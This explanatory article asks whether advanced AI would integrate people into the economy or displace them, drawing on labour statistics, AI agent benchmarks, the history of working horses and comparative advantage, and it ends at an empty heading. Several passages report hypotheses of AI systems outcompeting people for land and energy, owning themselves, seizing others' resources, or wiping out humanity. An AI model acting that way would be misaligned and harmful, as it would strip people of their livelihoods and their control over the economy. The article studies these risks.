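# Whether advanced AI would be integrated into human economies or displace people

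## What integration and displacement mean

Artificial intelligence may come to do most of the work that people are now paid to do. People might then remain in the economy, working beside AI systems, owning them or buying what they produce, or the economy might keep growing without people. An economy can grow while one of its participants disappears. American and European output, for example, rose through most of the twentieth century while working horses nearly disappeared from farms and streets.

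In this debate, integration means that a party takes part in an economy as a worker, owner or buyer because others gain from dealing with it or respect its claims. Displacement means that a party loses its work, its income, its resources or, at the extreme, its existence.

Opinion has tended to split by profession. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect AI to affect jobs much as the Industrial Revolution did, destroying some and creating others. Many AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or most cognitive tasks, to replace human labour quickly, especially once robots are also in use. By July 2026, members of both professions were signing the same letter, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It appeared with more than 200 signatures, including those of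 sixteen Nobel laureates, and had nearly 2,000 two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). One of the letter's four sentences, quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), mentions both "large-scale job displacement" and "major gains in living standards", which could happen at the same time. The signatories also ask leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans".

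### Some economic terms

Several words that often come up in arguments about AI and work, including "complements," have technical meanings in economics. The example of a wheat field is enough to explain them.

| People working the field | Harvest (sacks a year) | Added by the last person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 22 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 |

The land is a fixed input because nobody can make more of it in the period considered, so each extra person adds less than the one before. The extra output from one more unit of an input is that input's marginal product. In a competitive market, marginal product sets the input's pay, because a farmer would lose money by paying a worker more than the worker adds and would lose the worker to a neighbour by paying less. If there are many such fields and three workers for each, the wage is five sacks.

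Now suppose a worker needs four sacks a year to stay alive and fit for work. This amount is the worker's upkeep, or subsistence cost. With three workers to a field, each earns slightly more than that. With a fourth, the wage drops to three sacks, which is too little to live on.

The economist Anton Korinek thinks most people before the Industrial Revolution lived close to this limit. In the Malthusian age, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), land was scarce and the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to live on, so "the marginal human was dispensable." Then technology and machinery began to grow much faster than population. Labour became the scarce input, and wages rose with output, which has grown about twentyfold in advanced countries.

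Machines raised pay because they were mostly complements to workers. A complement makes another input more valuable, as a plough does for the person behind it. A substitute replaces the other input. Suppose a robot can do everything a field hand does and costs two sacks a year to buy and run. No farmer will then pay a person more than two sacks for the same work, but a person still needs four. The farmer replaces her workers with four robots, and the field's yield rises from 22 sacks to 25. After paying eight sacks for the robots, she keeps 17, up from seven.

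The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work. In that field it was 15 sacks out of 22, or 68%, and it fell to zero after the robots arrived. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, puts the US labour share at around 60% and reports that it has been remarkably stable for over a century.

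Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by using a resource in one way. Say the former field hands still own a vegetable garden, and a robot farm would rent it for six sacks a year. If they grow vegetables there instead, their opportunity cost is the six sacks of rent they give up each year, even though they pay nothing to use the garden.

### Jobs, income, resources, existence

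The field hands lost their jobs. Whether they lost anything more depends on what else they had and what other people were willing to give them.

Official statistics on displacement cover only jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025 after holding them for at least three years. The Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) defines displaced workers as people who lost jobs because their plant closed or moved, they had too little work to do, or their employer abolished their position or shift, whether or not AI was the cause. By January 2026, 66.1% of these people were working again, while 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had lost their place as workers as well as their jobs, having left the labour force.

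Losing income is separate from losing a job. Among people who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones, only about 49% of those who reported their pay were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. Pay can also fall without anyone losing a job, as when a translator keeps all her clients but they now send her machine drafts to correct at half the old rate. And a laid-off engineer who owns a lot of stock may hardly notice the missing salary.

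Economists use "resources" to mean things like land, housing, energy and food. A farmer whose crop no longer sells loses an income but still has the farm, while a tenant on a steady wage can lose a home because rents have doubled. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems might cause the tenant's problem on a large scale by outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy produces more in total. Korinek suggests that prices could move this way because factories can produce more machines but not more land, so computers, robots and human labour may all become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

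Someone who has lost all three may still live if a family, a charity or a state provides the upkeep. Displacement from existence happens when nobody provides it. It can also happen gently, as when owners stop breeding an animal whose work no longer covers its upkeep. Kulveit and colleagues think that sufficiently disempowered people, whom they define as unable to command resources or influence outcomes, could become unable to get even basic sustenance.

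### Worker, owner, buyer and input

A person usually has several roles in an economy at once. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas bring coffee to a customer, who can pay for it mainly because she does useful work elsewhere. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and wages finance much of that spending. Someone who stops working is therefore likely to buy much less, unless they have another source of income. A retired shareholder gets income from ownership, and a pensioner on state support gets it because voters and governments respect their claim to it.

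An input has no such claims, and what it helps produce belongs to whoever uses it. Diesel is an input, and so is an ox, which gets its upkeep but owns neither the plough nor the harvest. AI systems in 2026 are inputs too, since companies own them and collect what they earn. That could change if some AI systems come to effectively own themselves, a possibility Kulveit and colleagues mention. Such a system could save, invest and buy.

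Being useful does not guarantee being treated well. Cattle are numerous because people want beef and milk, and no one expects farms to stop raising them soon, but few people would want to trade places with them. Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison for one possible human future, in which people live like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". They also point out that human trafficking remains a widespread industry, sustained by demand. Trafficked workers are integrated into the economy, but on abusive terms. Even a sound argument that people would remain useful to AI systems therefore leaves open how people would live.

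### Relative and absolute displacement

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000, and people receive 120. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60% to 12%, which is relative displacement. If they instead received 40 of the 1,000 units, they would have less than before, and the displacement would be absolute.

Living standards depend on prices as well as income. If people's income doubles while food and housing triple in price, they can buy a third less food and housing, although they may be able to buy as much software and entertainment as they want. Whether they are better off depends on what they need most, so a statistic like GDP per person isn't enough to tell.

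Kulveit and colleagues draw the same distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. They consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards hold up, because people would no longer decide what the economy is for. A fair reply is that people whose incomes double are still materially better off, and that most people have never steered the economy. More worryingly, the paper argues that a small share may be hard to keep. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and citizens who have lost political influence would struggle to defend their remaining income. Relative displacement could then lead to absolute displacement, though this is a conjecture about politics and does not follow from the arithmetic.

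The best-known labour-market finding about AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. It found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. The 19% figure compares two groups, so it does not by itself show how many jobs were lost.

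### The main answers

One answer to the larger question is that trade continues, because people and AI systems will always differ in what they do relatively well, so each side gains by dealing with the other. Another is that wages may collapse, but people would live on transfers or on income from what they own. Korinek argues that a small share of fast-growing output would be enough to compensate the workers who lose, though he expects the politics to be difficult. Some think that AI systems would come to trade mainly with one another, leaving the human economy marginal beside a much larger one. The bleakest answer is that people would be outbid for the land and energy they live on. These answers can be true together or one after another.

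### What AI agents can do in late 2026

All of these answers concern AI that can do most paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how far off that is for work done on a computer. It uses 240 projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Most are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

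An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, gets the client's original brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which lists the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%.

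That is very fast, but 41.3% is not the share of jobs, or even of remote jobs, that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and work that requires dealing with other people, which raises the figure. They also left out back-end programming, because judges could not easily assess it in a browser, and that omission probably lowers it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The agents could not do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes.

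Cost also matters because the price of a substitute limits what a person can charge. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, not far below the median freelancer's fee. Anthropic has since priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below the model it replaced.

Models did less well on tasks from a real workplace. The research organisation Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the standards on average, and that all of that work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. They had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that task. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2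 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

We also can't tell from a high automation rate what happens to the freelancers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. AI may complement the work of the people who win those contracts. But clients with big projects may also be the ones who ask for AI, and OpenAI has an interest in promoting the first explanation.

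## What happened to working horses

Horses worked alongside new machines for a long time before machines replaced them. In the age of canals and railways, demand for horses in Britain and the United States held up and mostly grew. Between about 1915 and 1960, engines took over almost all the work horses did, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by nearly 90 percent.

### Canals and railways

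England's canal boom began around 1750. A horse can tow about 50 times as much weight on a canal as it can pull in a cart, so moving the same freight by canal took far fewer horses, and some observers expected canals to put a great many out of work. But canals made transport so much cheaper that people shipped far more goods, and demand for horses across the whole economy held steady or grew. It is hard to tell whether the canal routes themselves ended up with more horses, since that would have required traffic to grow about fiftyfold.

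Economists call the observers' mistake the lump of labour fallacy. It is the assumption that the amount of work to do is fixed, so any work a machine does must leave less for everyone else.

Railways looked like a worse threat, because a locomotive needs no horse at all. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 only one did. The owner of one coach service foresaw "annihilation" in 1831, and for coaches that competed directly with trains this was about right. But trains only go where there are rails. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian who treats the horse's decline as a warning about AI, says that the extra demand for short trips more than made up for the long trips that horses lost. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840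 and 1900, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

Locomotives replaced horses on main routes but increased demand for them for the last few miles of a journey, and for about seventy years the second effect was larger.

### Tractors and trucks

Horse numbers fell first in cities. The United States had 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, according to estimates that Olmstead and Rhode (2001) cite in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of how tractors spread.

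Farm horses lasted longer because the early machines could do few of their jobs. As White recounts in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, the steam tractors of the late nineteenth century weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet ground and sometimes exploded. The first gasoline tractors, on sale from 1902, were nearly as heavy. Ford's small Fordson, introduced in 1917, ploughed well and cost less than $1,000, but it was too low and too heavy to cultivate the soil between rows of growing plants.

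The average farm had three or four horses or mules in 1910. Ploughing took the most power, so farmers often had to keep one or two more animals than they needed for the rest of the year. An early tractor could replace the extra animals but not the others. In a 1915 sales booklet, the manufacturer International Harvester assured farmers that they would always have to keep some horses for the light jobs.

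Nine years later the same company was selling a tractor that could do many of the light jobs. Its Farmall stood high enough to pass over growing crops and had a power take-off, a shaft that carries the engine's power to a mower or harvester behind the tractor. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. Smaller changes, such as better air filters, also mattered. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early tractor buyer, recalled that before the better filters, his engines lost power and needed new valve work within a year. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses at all.

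In one statistical model of the tractor's spread between 1920 and 1960, the growth of farms accounts for an estimated 8% or so, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to farm wages accounts for another 22%. Most of the rest is linked only to the passage of time, which would include the effects of better machines and of farmers hearing about them.

The table combines their figures with the animal counts in Kilby (2007), *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*.

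| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 72% (1959) | 97% |

In 1940, about four in five farms with tractors also kept horses or mules, and an observer could easily have concluded that draft animals and tractors would go on working together. Some 53% of all farms had draft animals and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no draft animals. By 1954, the share with only tractors had grown to 38%, and the share with only draft animals had shrunk to 17%.

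The shift away from horses appeared in what farmers were buying before it appeared in what they were using. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of the pulling power that farms added each year, except at the bottom of the Depression.

### How many horses there were

Published figures for the peak range from about 20 million to almost 27 million, mostly because they count different animals. Olmstead and Rhode give 26.7 million in 1918, counting horses and mules of all ages on farms. Kilby's table also counts both horses and mules, but it has figures only for every fifth year, the highest being 26.5 million in 1915. Farmer Mac's *"Pasture" Prime?* (2025) puts the peak at about 20 million between 1910 and 1920. It mentions only horses, so it probably leaves out mules.

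Kilby's table may leave out city animals, since its 1910 figure of 24.0 million matches White's figure for farms alone. If it does, the true total that year was about 27.5 million.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that the number of horses and mules fell by nearly 88%, from just over 21 million in 1900, before the peak, to three million in 1960. The fall from 1900 was closer to 86%, and the larger figure fits a start around 1920.

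### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

A working horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres, more than a fifth of the cropland American farmers harvested. As tractors replaced the animals, farmers could use that land to grow other things, which pushed down the price of crops, including feed. Hay lost about half its value between 1910 and 1930.

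Horses also got cheaper. After inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Prices fell even where tractors were rare. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but a horse cost half as much as in 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their horses. California dealers who took horses in part payment for Caterpillar tractors shipped the horses south to keep them off the local market. Cheap horses gave southern farmers a reason to put off buying tractors.

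Economic historians kept finding that horses and tractors cost about the same. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this was because the market was still adjusting. The price of a horse reflects how much more its work is worth than its upkeep. As that margin shrank, the price fell, so a horse could still be a good buy.

The profit from keeping a horse can disappear even if its feed gets cheaper. Suppose a horse's work is worth $120 a year and its upkeep costs $100, of which $60 is feed and $40 is shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. The farmer makes $20 a year by keeping it. Tractors then halve the price of feed, so upkeep falls to $70. But a tractor can now do the same work for $60, so the horse's work is worth only $60 too, and the farmer loses $10 a year. If tractors improve until the work costs $35, the farmer loses money even if feed is free, because the rest of the upkeep still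 costs $40.

Tractors did little to reduce the other $40. In 1944, American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules, or roughly 65 hours per animal. This work was also becoming more expensive compared with using a tractor, because farm wages were rising relative to the cost of tractors and fuel. Tractors needed much less care. Between 1944 and 1960, the hours spent each year on animal care fell by almost 700 million, while those spent repairing and maintaining tractors and their equipment rose by about 100 million. Farmers also had to feed horses on days when there was no work for them, while tractors used fuel only when running.

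Speed mattered too. A pair of horses might plough an acre for less than a small tractor, but fail to finish ploughing the farm before the season ended. A farmer who ploughed more land in time with a tractor might earn more, even at a higher cost per acre.

### Fewer foals

Most of the displaced horses did not go to slaughter, at least at first. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000, or 6%. The share rose later but stayed below half. These figures exclude animals slaughtered elsewhere. Olmstead and Rhode think affection played a part, since many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor.

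The population fell mainly because owners stopped breeding replacements. Owners controlled breeding closely; in 1920 the country had more than eight million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions. To study breeders' decisions, Olmstead and Rhode use the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising a foal. When this ratio is below one, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one. A lasting 10% drop in the ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to the number of horses, by about 7% to 9%.

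Breeders reacted fast. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (the male donkeys that sire mules) typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was warning that farms were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals they needed each year. The average age of the animals rose from about nine in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935. Breeding recovered modestly during the Depression, when tractor sales slowed, but the recovery did not last.

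### The horses that remain

Kilby places the low point in the 1950s. Numbers have recovered since, though nobody knows exactly how far. For the early 2000s, the American Horse Council put the population at 9.2 million, the veterinarians' association at 5.1 million and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) at 3.75 million. The USDA counts only horses on farms that sell at least $1,000 of produce in a normal year, so it misses most horses in back gardens and riding stables. The Horse Council lobbies for the industry and benefits from a large number, but Kilby thinks its figure is the most complete. The council later estimated 7.2 million for 2017, according to EquiManagement's *Trends in the Equine Industry*. USDA farm censuses also show a decline, from 4.0 million horses and ponies in 2007 to 3.6 million in 2012. If the Horse Council is right, the country now has between a quarter and a third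 as many horses as it had horses and mules at the peak.

Hardly any horses pull ploughs today. In an international survey of almost 28,000 people involved with horses, two-thirds called their horse a partner or family member, and 1% called it a work animal, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, compare people's prospects to those of horses. In If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they write that, apart from a small number that stayed useful, today's horses "remain because we like them". They add that horses would have declined further if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. By analogy, people would survive alongside superintelligent AI only if they stayed useful to it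 or if it cared about them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither.

The claim about horses is mostly right, though "like" covers several things. Some owners love a particular animal. Others want to ride or watch races, and a faster machine is no substitute because the horse is part of what they are paying for. But Lowenstein points out that people were also fond of horses in the 1920s, just not enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them all. We can't infer from this history whether AI systems would care about people, which is the most important part of the argument.

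### Leontief's comparison with workers

The economist Wassily Leontief won the Nobel prize in 1973 for a method of tracing how industries use one another's products. He compared workers with horses several times. The fullest version is his chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. The argument goes roughly like this:

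1. A machine can in principle replace any worker who does a job by following specific instructions, and computers are taking on more and more complex mental work.
2. A worker who loses a job in one industry will not necessarily find one in another, just as there was not necessarily any other productive use for a displaced horse.
3. Lower wages can delay replacement, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor. But machines can keep improving without limit, and wages can fall only so far.
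4. New jobs in services make up for the losses for a while. This has to slow down once services are most of the economy, and computers are replacing people there too.
5. So competitive markets, left to themselves, will shrink the role of human workers as they shrank the role of horses.

Leontief thought creative imagination was the one human faculty machines could not replace. That exception already looks doubtful, because AI agents now complete some freelance projects, including animated advertisements and architectural plans.

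Leontief did not think workers would share the horses' fate. "But human beings are not horses; they can reason", he wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), adding that in a democracy they can also vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He wanted shorter working hours for people, with public payments to make up the lost income.

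Leontief was wrong about the timing. In 1982 he wrote that American unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and it had just passed 10%. But unemployment has since stayed at 5.5% or lower for several long stretches, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes. Inequality, which Leontief had also worried about, did grow. A 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, in its chapter *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, predicted fewer factory jobs but not necessarily significant national unemployment in that decade or the next. Leontief himself, in a later study with Duchin, concluded that under certain conditions automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

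This shows that computers up to then had not replaced workers the way tractors replaced horses, but it doesn't rule out that some machine could. A prediction in 1850 that the working horse would disappear would have seemed wrong for more than sixty years.

In *What would "peak human" look like?*, the economist Brad DeLong makes a similar complaint about the usual reassurance that machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and this creates new jobs. He observes that, by the same reasoning, horses would have found enough new work to cover the cost of keeping them.

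### What makes people different

Brynjolfsson and McAfee begin with another common reassurance, that there will always be work because human wants are unlimited. They reply that Americans' demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this didn't help horses because cars could meet that demand.

In "Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?" (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue that Leontief's comparison of workers to horses missed several differences. Most importantly, they think people want some things specifically from other people, such as plays, coaching, therapy and a bartender who knows them. They also expected people to stay ahead of machines in dexterity and common sense for at least another decade. Even if human work did lose most of its value, people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote or revolt.

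People want to deal with other people, which is a good reason to expect some jobs to last. But racehorses still have jobs for a similar reason, and racing and riding support far fewer horses than farms and cities once did. People probably want more from one another than from horses, though Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that this demand may not be enough to employ everyone.

Unlike horses, people can vote and revolt on their own behalf. This can change who gets the income from machines, or slow their adoption, without making anyone's work more valuable. Horses had to rely on people with an interest in keeping them. The Horse Association of America campaigned for them and blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, but farmers kept buying tractors.

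### Testing the comparison

**Early machines are poor substitutes.** The history of horses supports Leontief on this point. For decades tractors supplemented horses, doing some jobs well and others badly, and farmers could infer little from this about how far tractors would eventually replace horses. However, Leontief's argument doesn't need the stronger idea that machines improve without limit. According to White, the basic design of the tractor had settled by about 1938 and changed little over the next thirty years, except that tractors got bigger and more powerful. Tractors only had to become good enough at a short list of jobs, and horses then kept disappearing for another twenty years. The list of human jobs is much longer, and people keep adding to it. The history of horses can't show whether AI could do all of those jobs.

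**Horses could not choose new work, but their owners could choose it for them.** An owner who could earn money by moving a displaced horse to another job had every reason to do so, and in the nineteenth century owners did this on a large scale. After 1920, displaced horses had no other job that would cover their upkeep. People's main advantage over horses is that they can learn new work, as when a ploughman becomes a welder or a clerk, which no amount of training would have let a horse do.

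The tractor displaced people as well as horses, so the two can be compared directly. By 1960 it had cut the need for farm labour by about 1.7 million workers. The number of people working on American farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, according to Steckel and White. Many farm workers, or their children, moved to cities and took jobs in factories and services. This was often painful, but White estimates that without the tractor the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955.

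The same machine put horses out of work permanently, while people moved into new jobs. DeLong suggests this was because every engine and loom needed something to steer it and keep it on track, and nothing did that as well as a human brain. The factory jobs existed because machines could not do them alone. If AI systems can also do the steering, the farm workers' experience is a much weaker guide.

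**Owners controlled breeding.** The comparison with people fails most clearly here, because owners' control over breeding is why fewer jobs for horses led to fewer horses. The owner decided whether a mare had a foal, paid for the foal's upkeep and in most cases wanted its work in return. When the work was no longer worth the upkeep, the owner didn't breed the mare.

People decide for themselves whether to have children. Farm families once relied on their children's labour, but few parents today have a child because they expect to profit from its wages. Nothing like Dobbin's q links the demand for human work to the number of births. Birth rates are low in many of the countries with the highest wages. If demand for human work collapsed, people might have fewer children because they felt poor or insecure, or more if they had enough money from another source and more free time.

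People can live without earning their own upkeep, as children and most retired people do. While the number of farm workers fell by more than half, the US population more than tripled, from 92 million to almost 310 million. But most people who left farming had other wages to live on, so this doesn't show what would happen if wages disappeared everywhere. Losing all wages would shrink the human population, as losing work shrank the horse population, only if people also lost their savings, public support and help from one another, or if food and housing came to cost more than these could cover.

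## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it does not

A person can be worse than an AI system at every job and still have a comparative advantage in some of them, meaning that the person gives up less by doing those jobs than the AI system would. Economists who expect people to keep finding work often rely on this idea.

### Ricardo's result

The English economist David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in 1817, in a chapter called *On Foreign Trade*. In his example, England needs 100 men working for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine. Portugal needs 90 men to make the same cloth and 80 to make the same wine, so it is better at both. If England swaps its cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets the wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets the cloth for the work of 80 instead of 90.

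If two parties have different opportunity costs, and each can refuse to trade, some exchange will leave both at least as well off as they would be without trade. This holds for individuals as well as countries. Ricardo imagines two men who can both make hats and shoes, one of whom is 20% better at hats and 33% better at shoes. Both gain if the better worker makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

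The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, so it does not show whether people are better off than they were before a new competitor arrived. A man who ploughs for a whole village can lose most of his income when someone buys a tractor, and still gain from the few jobs he has left. The theory also does not determine how the parties split the gains from trade.

### A horse and a tractor

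Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

A farmer who owns both has three acres to plough each day and can sell any hauling he has time for.

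| What the horse does | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 20 |
| Hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Ploughs one acre | 3 | 30 |

The tractor can plough all three acres in three-fifths of the day, which leaves time to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles, twice what the horse could have hauled.

If a neighbour owns the horse, he and the farmer can trade. The neighbour could haul 5 ton-miles of his own goods, or he could plough an acre for the farmer, who hauls 7 ton-miles for him in return. By trading, the neighbour gains 2 ton-miles. The farmer saves 10 ton-miles of tractor time and uses 7 of them hauling for the neighbour, so he gains 3. Any rate between 5 and 10 ton-miles an acre would leave both better off.

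The example so far assumes that the horse costs nothing to keep. Suppose instead that its upkeep is $1.50 a day and hauling sells for 20 cents a ton-mile. The extra 10 ton-miles bring in $2.00, so a farmer who owns the horse makes 50 cents a day by keeping it. If the price of hauling falls to 10 cents, the same ton-miles bring in only $1.00 and he loses 50 cents a day. In general, if hauling sells for *p* a ton-mile and upkeep is *u* a day, keeping the horse is profitable only when 10*p* is more than *u*.

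The horse's comparative advantage is the same at both prices. It determines which job the horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but not whether he should keep it.

Real costs could be just as unfavourable to the horse. In 1920 Commercial Motor, a British magazine about motor vehicles, calculated that three teams of horses would take more than eight weeks to plough 100 acres, at 52 shillings and sixpence an acre including labour. A tractor did it in 25 days for less than 30 shillings an acre, including interest and depreciation. The magazine may have favoured the tractor, but a farmer who could get an acre ploughed by tractor for 30 shillings would not pay a horse owner 52.

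### Being able to refuse

In Ricardo's example, England can turn down Portugal's offer and make its own wine. A party's outside option is what it gets by refusing. A party that can refuse will trade only if the trade leaves it at least that well off, which is why both sides gain.

If one party owns the other, the work may be divided as it would be under trade, but the owned party need not gain. A farmer has his horse plough because that brings in the most money, whether he feeds it well or badly. If Portugal had conquered England, the Portuguese king could have made the English weave cloth and sent them no wine in return. The two countries together might have produced as much as they would have by trading, but whether the English were better off would have depended on the king.

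The stronger party may also have a better choice than trading. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a person who can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules of energy. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person spent on one, so it would gain far more by taking the energy, unless something protects the person's property.

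An outside option can get worse without anyone using force. Few people today could live off their own fields if they refused to work for others. People could go on trading with one another, but only if they kept enough land, energy and machinery to do so.

### A fixed number of workers

The farmer had one tractor. At 20 cents a ton-mile, a tractor that hauls all day earns $10. If it costs $5 a day to buy and run, people will keep buying tractors and hauling with them until the price of hauling falls to 10 cents. At that price, a tractor only just covers its cost and the horse loses money.

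A tractor ploughs an acre in a fifth of a day, and that time now costs $1, so nobody will pay more than $1 for a horse to plough an acre. The horse still earns more by ploughing than by hauling, which would earn it 50 cents. But its pay now depends on the cost of a tractor and on how many horses it takes to do the work of one.

Ricardo saw that his example depended on limits to the movement of capital and labour. If English capital and labour could move freely, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would benefit from having Portugal make both the wine and the cloth. He thought capital mostly stayed at home because owners worried about its safety abroad and disliked leaving their own country. Investors in AI face less of an obstacle, because they can spend money on computers instead of wages without sending it abroad.

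### The cost of working together

The tractor hauls 5 ton-miles an hour over a ten-hour day. If its driver has to stop for two hours to harness the horse, feed it and check its work, the tractor hauls 10 fewer ton-miles, which cancels the gain from using the horse.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the blogger Steve Newman argues that an AI system could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. An employer would also have to find the right person and agree on a price. If these costs exceed the value of the work, hiring someone loses money even at a wage of zero.

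### Work of similar quality

The example also assumes that the horse ploughs as well as the tractor. Suppose the horse finishes its acre late in the season, and that acre's harvest is worth $3 less. The farmer then loses more than the $2 he makes from the extra hauling.

Newman points out that most jobs use something valuable besides the worker's time. A surgeon works on a patient, and a delivery driver is in charge of a van. Few people would choose a cheaper human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. A lower price could more easily make up for a worse translation or garden wall.

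### Pay that covers upkeep

Ricardo's example assumes that the workers exist whether or not the two countries trade, so it doesn't need to include the cost of keeping them alive. In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked Korinek whether comparative advantage means that machines can never replace human labour. Korinek replied that an exchange can benefit both sides without giving workers enough to live on.

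Suppose a woman can earn $3 a day without AI systems and $5 by trading with them. She gains from the trade, but if food and rent cost $10 a day, she can't live on either amount. Even without advanced AI, about one in five people in Africa is undernourished, although nearly all of them must have a comparative advantage in something.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same argument and adds that AI could remove the floor under wages. When only people can do the work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and employers would have to pay the remaining workers more, but employers who could use AI instead would not have to raise wages.

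### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

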